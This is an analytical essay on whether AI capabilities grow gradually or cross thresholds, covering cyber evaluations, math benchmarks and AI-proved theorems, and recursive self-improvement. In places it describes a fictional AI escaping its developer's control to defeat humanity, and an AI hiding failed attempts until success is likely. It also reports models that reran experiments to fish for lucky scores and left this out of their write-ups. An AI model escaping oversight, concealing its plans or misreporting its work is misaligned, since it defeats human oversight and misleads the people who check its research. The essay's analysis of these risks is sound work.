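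Jobs also have different thresholds. Gross finds that tractors spread through wheat-growing counties in the 1920s, corn-growing counties in the 1930s, and counties that mainly grew hay in the 1940s. If 1,000 occupations each switched to AI within a single year, but those years were spread evenly over 25, only 4% would switch in any one year. National statistics would show a gradual change even though the switch was sudden for the people in each occupation.

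This averaging works less well when many jobs depend on the same missing capability. Corn took up about 40% of field-crop land in the early 1920s, and most corn farms needed a tractor that could work between the rows. Gross estimated that tractor adoption in the Midwest would have been about 26% higher in 1930 if tractors had spread as quickly in corn areas as in wheat areas. For AI, the missing capability could be working for a long time without serious errors, because so many office jobs require it. The thresholds for those jobs might then be close together, although differences in regulation, cost and customers' trust would still spread out the effects.

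### Could dangerous abilities arrive suddenly?

The same reasoning appears in a dispute about AI risk. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, includes a story about an AI called Sable. Sable learns to copy itself out of its developer's control, design viruses, persuade people and do AI research, and it combines these abilities to defeat humanity. Critics including the philosopher Will MacAskill reply that AI has progressed gradually, so the world would probably have warning of such abilities. MacAskill accepts that the change could still take only months or years.

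Defenders of the story answer that critics should focus on whether an AI can outwit the people trying to stop it. Its intelligence may rise only a little each day, but it could go from sometimes outwitting them to reliably doing so in a fairly short time.

The chess formula supports the logic of this answer but doesn't give the speed. The blog post *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* contrasts the fear that AI could cross the range of human ability very quickly with the roughly fifty years that chess programs took to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Going from winning 10% of the points to winning 90% against one particular player took only about 15 of those years. At ten times the pace, that would take about 18 months. The chess figures can't settle how much time there would be for governments and companies, because nobody can give an AI an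 Elo rating for outwitting them and they would adapt.

An ability can also be dangerous long before it is reliable. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The failed attempts could serve as a warning if people notice them. An AI pursuing its own plan might avoid giving this warning by waiting until it was likely to succeed.

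The critics have a stronger case when a plan needs several abilities. These may not arrive together, which would let developers study the early ones while the plan is still impossible. The defenders reply that developers may not know which abilities to test for. A delay in one ability also gives the others time to improve, so the system could be more dangerous when the last one arrives than if all had come at once. Both points can be true, because a delay helps only if people use it to find out what is still missing and prepare for it.

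For ordinary work, Mollick recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI can almost do, and trying them again with each new model. A safety tester could do the same, but a system tested on a complete dangerous plan would fail until it could do every part. The tester would learn more by supplying the missing part by hand, in a safe setting, and seeing whether the system can do the rest. Similarly, hints revealed differences between models that all scored zero without them.

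## Were the 2026 advances in computer security and mathematics jumps?

Two advances in 2026 struck many people as leaps. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so capable of attacking software that it gave access only to selected partners. In November, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

Under the working definition, "the same but better" is adequate when the same variables describe the new system, the same formula predicts it, and the same decisions follow. Both advances changed people's decisions. It is harder to tell whether they also required new variables or broke an earlier trend.

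### How far ahead of trend was Mythos Preview?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos Preview two kinds of exercise. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to use a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other exercise was a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

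AISI later tested a newer version of the same model. It completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to separate the models clearly, because a model with a true success rate of 45% would have six or more successes about a quarter of the time and three or fewer about as often.

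AISI also tracks an 80% time horizon for security tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends.

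AISI could not measure how far above the trend Mythos Preview was. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The size of a jump also depends on the trend used for comparison. A model with twice the expected time horizon is 8 months ahead if horizons double every 8 months, but 4.7 months ahead if they double every 4.7 months.

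Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* reached a more skeptical conclusion after pooling the security results that were public about four weeks after the announcement. Its median estimates were that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead, with 90th-percentile estimates of 2.6 and 4.8 months. It put Mythos Preview one or two months ahead on general ability.

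Part of the disagreement arises because Point Estimate used AISI's results for the earlier of the model's two versions, which Epoch AI agrees was very close to GPT-5.5. The rest comes largely from the choice of tests. Point Estimate's best evidence against a large jump was CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 old software flaws. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly as the trend predicted. But Epoch AI suspects that unclear instructions keep even excellent models from scoring much higher on CyberGym. If so, two models of quite different ability could get similar scores. Epoch AI also had results from newer and harder benchmarks, so its estimate is the better guide to the version that Anthropic's partners received.

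One of Point Estimate's objections still applies. Most models in a trend are dated from their public release, but Mythos Preview was dated from its announcement, when no public release was expected soon. A company can make any model look ahead of the trend by announcing it early. Epoch AI's interval for the lead starts at 3 months, so a correction of a few months could remove much of the lead.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

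The evidence for a break in trend is mainly about writing *exploits*, code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. An attacker has to find the flaw first, and models can improve at these two skills separately. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index test exploit writing. In Anthropic's tests, earlier models rarely wrote the most serious kind of exploit, while Mythos Preview often did.

Today's models have nearly maxed out every public benchmark Epoch AI knows of for finding software flaws, so it looked at what companies found in their own software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave partners access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in usage credits. In April, the number of newly recorded serious flaws across 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above that level.

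A surge in spending could explain much of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model finds one flaw for every $1,000 spent on searching. A company that raises its budget from $10,000 to $35,000 might find 35 flaws instead of 10, an increase of 250%, without a better model. To separate the effect of spending from the effect of a better model, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

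The closest thing to such a test was the search of curl, a code library that experts and several AI tools had already searched thoroughly. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but four were false alarms and the other was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that earlier AIs were already very good at this work. That is plausible, but even a much better model would find little in code with few flaws left, so we can't infer from curl how the models compare on ordinary software.

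Other reports are mixed. Anthropic showcased flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models also recognize several of them, although recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as capable as elite security researchers but found no new kinds of flaw among its discoveries. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

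Skill at writing exploits also makes a model more useful for finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. If each report takes an hour to check, a programmer spends an average of ten hours per real flaw when one report in ten is correct, but only two when half are. The curl maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare both noticed that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. Fewer false alarms can change how a security team works even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessor.

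### What came after Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, nine days later. On the company's version of the capabilities index, which measures general ability, its leading models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and within the margin of error.

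Opus 4.7 was therefore back on the earlier trend, but it was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so its result did not show that progress in the best models had slowed. Nine days was also too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much in building Opus 4.7. The result is evidence against the idea that Anthropic had found a method that immediately improved all its models. A one-time step, such as training an unusually large model, would produce the same pattern.

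In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was only modestly better at security tasks than Mythos Preview. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, where the company's previous model had scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, a similar test, it scored 42.4%, up from 30.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* raises the concern that models may have seen the old flaws in these tests during training, so the company also built a test from flaws of the previous three months. These gains don't prove that progress had sped up. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the old trend in April, that trend would have reached its level by November anyway.

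Exploit writing was several months ahead of trend, flaw finding showed no clear break from trend, and Opus 4.7 was on trend. A forecaster needs separate variables for the two skills and for spending, but all three variables existed before Mythos Preview. The case for a new description rests mostly on decisions about releasing models and repairing flaws. Anthropic withheld a model from general release, and Epoch AI expects that if such models were widely available, companies would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. This is a use threshold, and it would matter regardless of whether the model was seven months early or exactly on time.

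### FrontierMath's hardest problems

Mathematics has a longer series of scores. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult problems with known answers. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 48 problems. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025 and 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to measure further progress.

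Two intermediate results help show whether the rise was steady. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The table's last column gives the log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), which rise in a straight line if the score follows the standard S-curve.

| Date | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
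| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | −2.9 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 |

From July to March, the log-odds rose by about 0.31 a month. Six more months at that rate would have taken the score to about 79%, so the trend accounts for most of the rise from 38%. The score would have reached 97.6% in about May 2027, so GPT-6 Astra was about eight months ahead of the trend. That estimate is sensitive to small differences in score, because near 100% they make large differences in log-odds. A score of 95% would have been only about five months ahead. Epoch AI had also revised the problems in the meantime.

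Another possible explanation is that OpenAI knew some of the questions, but GPT-5.4 Pro's results showed no sign that this had helped. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had withheld.

GPT-6 Astra was also unusually strong in mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 170 on a mathematics version of the index, compared with 166 overall and 164 for software, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. Part of GPT-6 Astra's lead on Tier 4 may therefore reflect where OpenAI put its effort rather than a general change of pace.

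A result can surprise most forecasters and still be close to what a simple formula would have predicted. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 57% chance that the best score at the end of the year would be between 60% and 80%, and only a 4% chance that it would be 90% or more. Yet the straight line from the earlier scores reaches about 91% by December.

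### From test questions to open problems

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. The best arrangements known were based on square grids, where the number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that if the largest possible number of pairs is written as n raised to some power, that power approaches 1 as n grows.

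The model found arrangements in which it stays above 1 by a fixed amount. They use *number fields*, systems of numbers that extend the ordinary fractions with solutions to equations. The usual grid comes from a simple one, which adds the square root of −1. Larger fields contain many more numbers of size exactly 1, and each gives a different step of length 1 from one point to another. In simplified form, a field of size f gives n = B^f points, and an average point has C^f others at distance 1, where B and C are fixed numbers above 1. Each pair contains two points, so the number of pairs is

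½ × B^f × C^f = ½ × n^(1 + log C / log B)

The extra term, log C / log B, does not shrink as f grows. It is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in a version mathematicians worked out afterwards, which is too small to affect any set of points a person could draw. But any fixed amount above zero disproves the conjecture.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the disproof in a single attempt, and that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. It also traces most of the proof's ingredients to earlier work. Mathematicians had already used infinite sequences of number fields to design codes and pack spheres, and the idea of looking for counterexamples in number fields was not entirely new. The new step was to let the field grow without limit instead of keeping it fixed. The mathematician Will Sawin found a simpler version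 after reading the proof. So the model disproved a conjecture that no person had disproved, but it did so by extending methods that experts recognized.

Larger results followed within six months, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In October, it released 706 significant results at once. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. The hypothesis limits how much the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate.

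According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several checking programs.

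### Do new theorems continue the test scores?

Steady progress could produce a run of famous proofs. A model gets no credit for an open problem until its whole argument is right, as on an exact-match test. On this view, open problems are just harder than the questions models already answer, and they vary in difficulty, so a model that improves smoothly would solve them one after another.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, provides some support. It tested five AIs on 68 of Erdős's open problems, giving each AI $300 of computing per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4, but its score on this next benchmark was about as low as the best models' scores on Tier 4 a year earlier.

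The famous proofs were produced under very different conditions from the Tier 4 scores. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's point that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how much they spent or how much people guided the model. If a company tried 1,000 problems with a 3% chance of solving each, it could announce about 30 new theorems. The number of announcements therefore depends on how many problems people try and how much they spend, as well as on the model's ability. No published formula connects these variables to Tier 4 scores, so nobody can say whether the theorems were on trend.

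There are also reasons to want a new description. Whoever writes a test question already knows the answer, but on an open problem somebody has to establish that the AI is right. In the Riemann case, a computer did this before any person understood the argument. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to over 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians usually expect a proof to show them why a statement is true. This proof guarantees that the statement is true but doesn't yet show them why, and a test score doesn't measure that difference.

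Not all AI proofs have this separation. Nine mathematicians turned the unit distance argument into a short paper that other experts can follow. The separation may also end in the Riemann case, since mathematicians are now studying the code for new ideas. Tao had said in March that people prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields. If Claude's proof contains either, that would be strong evidence that the model can do more than extend known methods. If it is instead a very large combination of familiar steps, "the same but better" will describe the mathematics fairly well.

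Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had shared parts of a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. Experts are still checking the proof. If it is correct, a person solved the problem at about the same time as Claude, which makes Claude's success weaker evidence of an ability that people lack.

### What experts had expected

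The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting project, collected answers from 277 experts in August and September 2025 on when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one (*Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The news site Aigazine puts the figure for 2030 at 20%, which is about 4% for the first year if spread evenly over five years. OpenAI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, about a year after the survey.

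Forecasts for the rest of 2026 were also too low. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a strong forecasting record, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Several misses in the same direction suggest that experts underestimated the pace of progress, though a single miss at 10% would prove little.

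But these forecasts were judgments, not extrapolations from a fitted trend. The Tier 4 scores stayed close to a steady trend until March 2026 and then rose above it. The open problems were solved much earlier than experts expected, but that doesn't show a break from a trend, because there was no trend line to compare them with.

### How early-career mathematicians responded

The remaining condition concerns decisions, and an October 2026 survey gives some evidence on it. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic post.

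The survey began as a questionnaire within one department and then spread, so people who were worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. It also measured expectations, asking whether the probability of continuing had changed (Romero, 2026, reproduces the question in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*). Someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would count among the 70%, and nobody yet knows how many will leave.

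The answers about daily work are better evidence of a change that has already happened. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that over half of the respondents who used AI in their research disliked using it. Even so, more than 60% paid for a subscription themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this spending mainly to fear of falling behind colleagues who use the best models to search the literature, write code and work on proofs. Almost all the answers came in before OpenAI released its 706 results on October 6, and more than a month before the Riemann proof.

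## Is there a point at which growth in ability changes its own course?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles, which were early nuclear reactors. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance will probably grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply on average. In a few "supercritical" minds, one idea may grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument that it could.

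Suppose each event causes k more events on average. One event leads to k events in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

| Events that each event causes (k) | Total events from one start | Events in the 100th generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.4 |
| 1 | No limit | 1 |
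| 1.01 | No limit | 2.7 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 13,800 |

The physics is the same in every row, and a neutron in the last row is no more powerful than one in the first. But below k = 1 every chain dies out, while above it the average chain grows until something such as a shortage of fuel stops it. This feedback threshold is the clearest case of a small change in quantity producing a different kind of behavior.

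Growth above the threshold can still be slow. At k = 1.01, the number of events doubles about every 70 generations, which would take about 17 years if each generation lasted three months. Nuclear piles are dangerous because their generations last a tiny fraction of a second.

### When better AI produces better AI

AI research may contain a similar loop, since better AI can do more research and that research can produce better AI. By November 2026, according to AISI's *Technical primer*, AI agents were writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments, and on some projects they were proposing and testing their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

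Many people call this loop recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) points out that some use the term for any feedback and others only for research done without people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask more precisely whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

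I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. A common model of research includes both effects. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given set of computers, and let E be the amount of research labor. Then

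rate of change of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress; when λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed team, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of computers. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to

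A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. When research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, and that efficiency supplies the next round of effort, each round is quicker than the last.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through an example using the economist Parker Whitfill's estimates of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this with two invented cases, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

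| λ | β | r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 28 months | 78 months | No limit |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 months | 12 months | No limit |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4 months | 1 month | 51 months |

In the last row, an endless series of doublings fits into about four years, because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor and so have a finite sum, like the events in a subcritical pile. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must fail before the four years are up. It is more useful for showing that growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, which takes just under four years in this example.

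As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes, a rise in A means more copies of the same worker, so the formula describes an explosion of labor, not of intelligence. That paper treats the result as something like a lower bound, since AI could also use its research time to make itself smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and in its model growth explodes only if both are above 1. With returns of 1.4 for efficiency and 0.8 for capability, for example, progress would slow down. The papers therefore disagree about whether greater intelligence is necessary for acceleration or just another way to achieve it.

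### How strong is the feedback?

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a study by Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed on returns to software research. That study estimated r in several settings and found that returns might be high enough for accelerating growth, but the evidence was not conclusive. Whitfill's figures should also be treated with caution, because λ = 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, and large teams rarely work that well.

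Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1 because they assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples every year while the staff and computing power devoted to research also roughly triple. But in the studies they cite, estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 2.5 times for large pretraining runs to 10 times for the whole development process. If research effort triples, those figures give an r of 0.8 and 2.1. Progress under fully automated research would slow down at the first value and accelerate at the second, so the conclusion depends on which study is used.

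AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. Gaining one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, or about 15% more training compute. If r is 1, the loop can sustain itself only if a one-point gain raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this condition, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

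The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this is a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

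Their figures imply a loop with a strength of about 0.56, which is below the threshold of 1 and therefore subcritical in Turing's terms. If staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates, a loop of strength k below 1 eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − k), the same formula as for the pile. Progress would become 2.3 times as fast at a strength of 0.56, or five times as fast at 0.8, and then stay at that pace. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal without crossing the threshold, and for the first few years it might be hard to tell a loop of strength 0.9 from one of 1.05.

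### Why the feedback might weaken

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long, which makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would only double the pace. Each further improvement in AI therefore speeds up research by less, which weakens the feedback between better AI and faster AI research.

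Researchers could respond by designing experiments that need less computing power. How much this would help depends on how easily thought can replace computing, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* The 2026 paper, which they later worked on with Cunningham, calls the findings inconclusive. More recent evidence from OpenAI is just as hard to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the number of experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August 2026. But computing power and use of the company's coding agent, Codex, also increased, so the record doesn't show whether experiments are holding research back yet.

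A shortage of computing power for training could also stop the loop. Some new methods pay off only in large training runs, so inventing more of them is useless until the developer has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing.

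The loop can also run out of things that AI is good at improving. Suppose training has two necessary parts that use the same amount of computing, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. Total efficiency can then at most double, however much AI improves that part. Other improvements have a natural limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In both cases r may be above 1 for a while and then fall below it, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

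Such a spurt could also be narrow. The loop requires only the skills used to improve algorithms, and computers can often check the results easily. Progress in these skills could accelerate while AI's usefulness in most other jobs kept growing at its old pace. Economic data would then show nothing unusual, at least for some time.

Other feedback could make up for these limits. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), better AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. But data centers take time to build, and local opposition can stop them. Cunningham and colleagues note that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. In its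 note on their paper, METR finds none of the reasons for a slowdown overwhelming and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes it. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff, who took no payment for the assessment, held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

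On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The company had made roughly two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. That might mean the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

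The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. With the unreleased models included, a lasting change of pace is more likely.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid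 helping its competitors. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the figure of 1.9 is right and AI caused all of it, research at Anthropic may not have crossed the feedback threshold. A loop with a strength of just under 0.5 would eventually produce the same speed-up, and then the pace would stop rising. METR would need more than one year of data to tell the two cases apart, because it would have to see whether the pace keeps rising when staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

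A company that waited for a clear answer might wait too long, so Anthropic has also set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. This is a stipulated threshold, which a company can act on without knowing r. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed this threshold.

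### Can models invent new training methods?

For AI to do all the research, it would have to come up with new methods as well as carry out other people's. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026, as Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes during post-training. It then gave two models that had never seen the paper on this invention a strong existing method and asked them to find a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

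OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. But its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even this gain seemed to come from older methods it already had access to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. This matters for the feedback loop because a person has to check research that may be misleading, which uses up some of the time that AI saves.

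The difficulty went beyond coming up with new ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out during the study, had probably been trained on the human paper, but they still did not fully match its results. Neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

The test covers one invention and a handful of models, so it can't show how often AI would succeed elsewhere. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. The result doesn't contradict METR's, because an AI that writes code and runs experiments can double the pace of a research team whose members still supply the ideas and check the results. But the human share of the work then limits how much further the pace can rise, as it does in the project that has to wait for its experiments.

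### The argument from human evolution

All these estimates concern research that people already know how to measure. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares make a different argument for a threshold. They start with human evolution, the only known case of evolution producing a species that could travel to the moon.

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and people have no extra module for engineering. At that level, the main difference is that human brains are three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees opened up quickly by the standards of evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if gradual growth crossed a threshold in our ancestors, it can probably do so in AI. Nobody knows what the human threshold was, so we can't measure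 how far AI is from a similar one.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that size alone is enough, and the history of AI suggests that it isn't. By their figures, language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, or more than six triplings, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The models became much more useful, but no single tripling produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. The next tripling still could, especially if some other ability has to be good enough first. Yudkowsky and Soares mention long-term memory and continuous learning as candidates.

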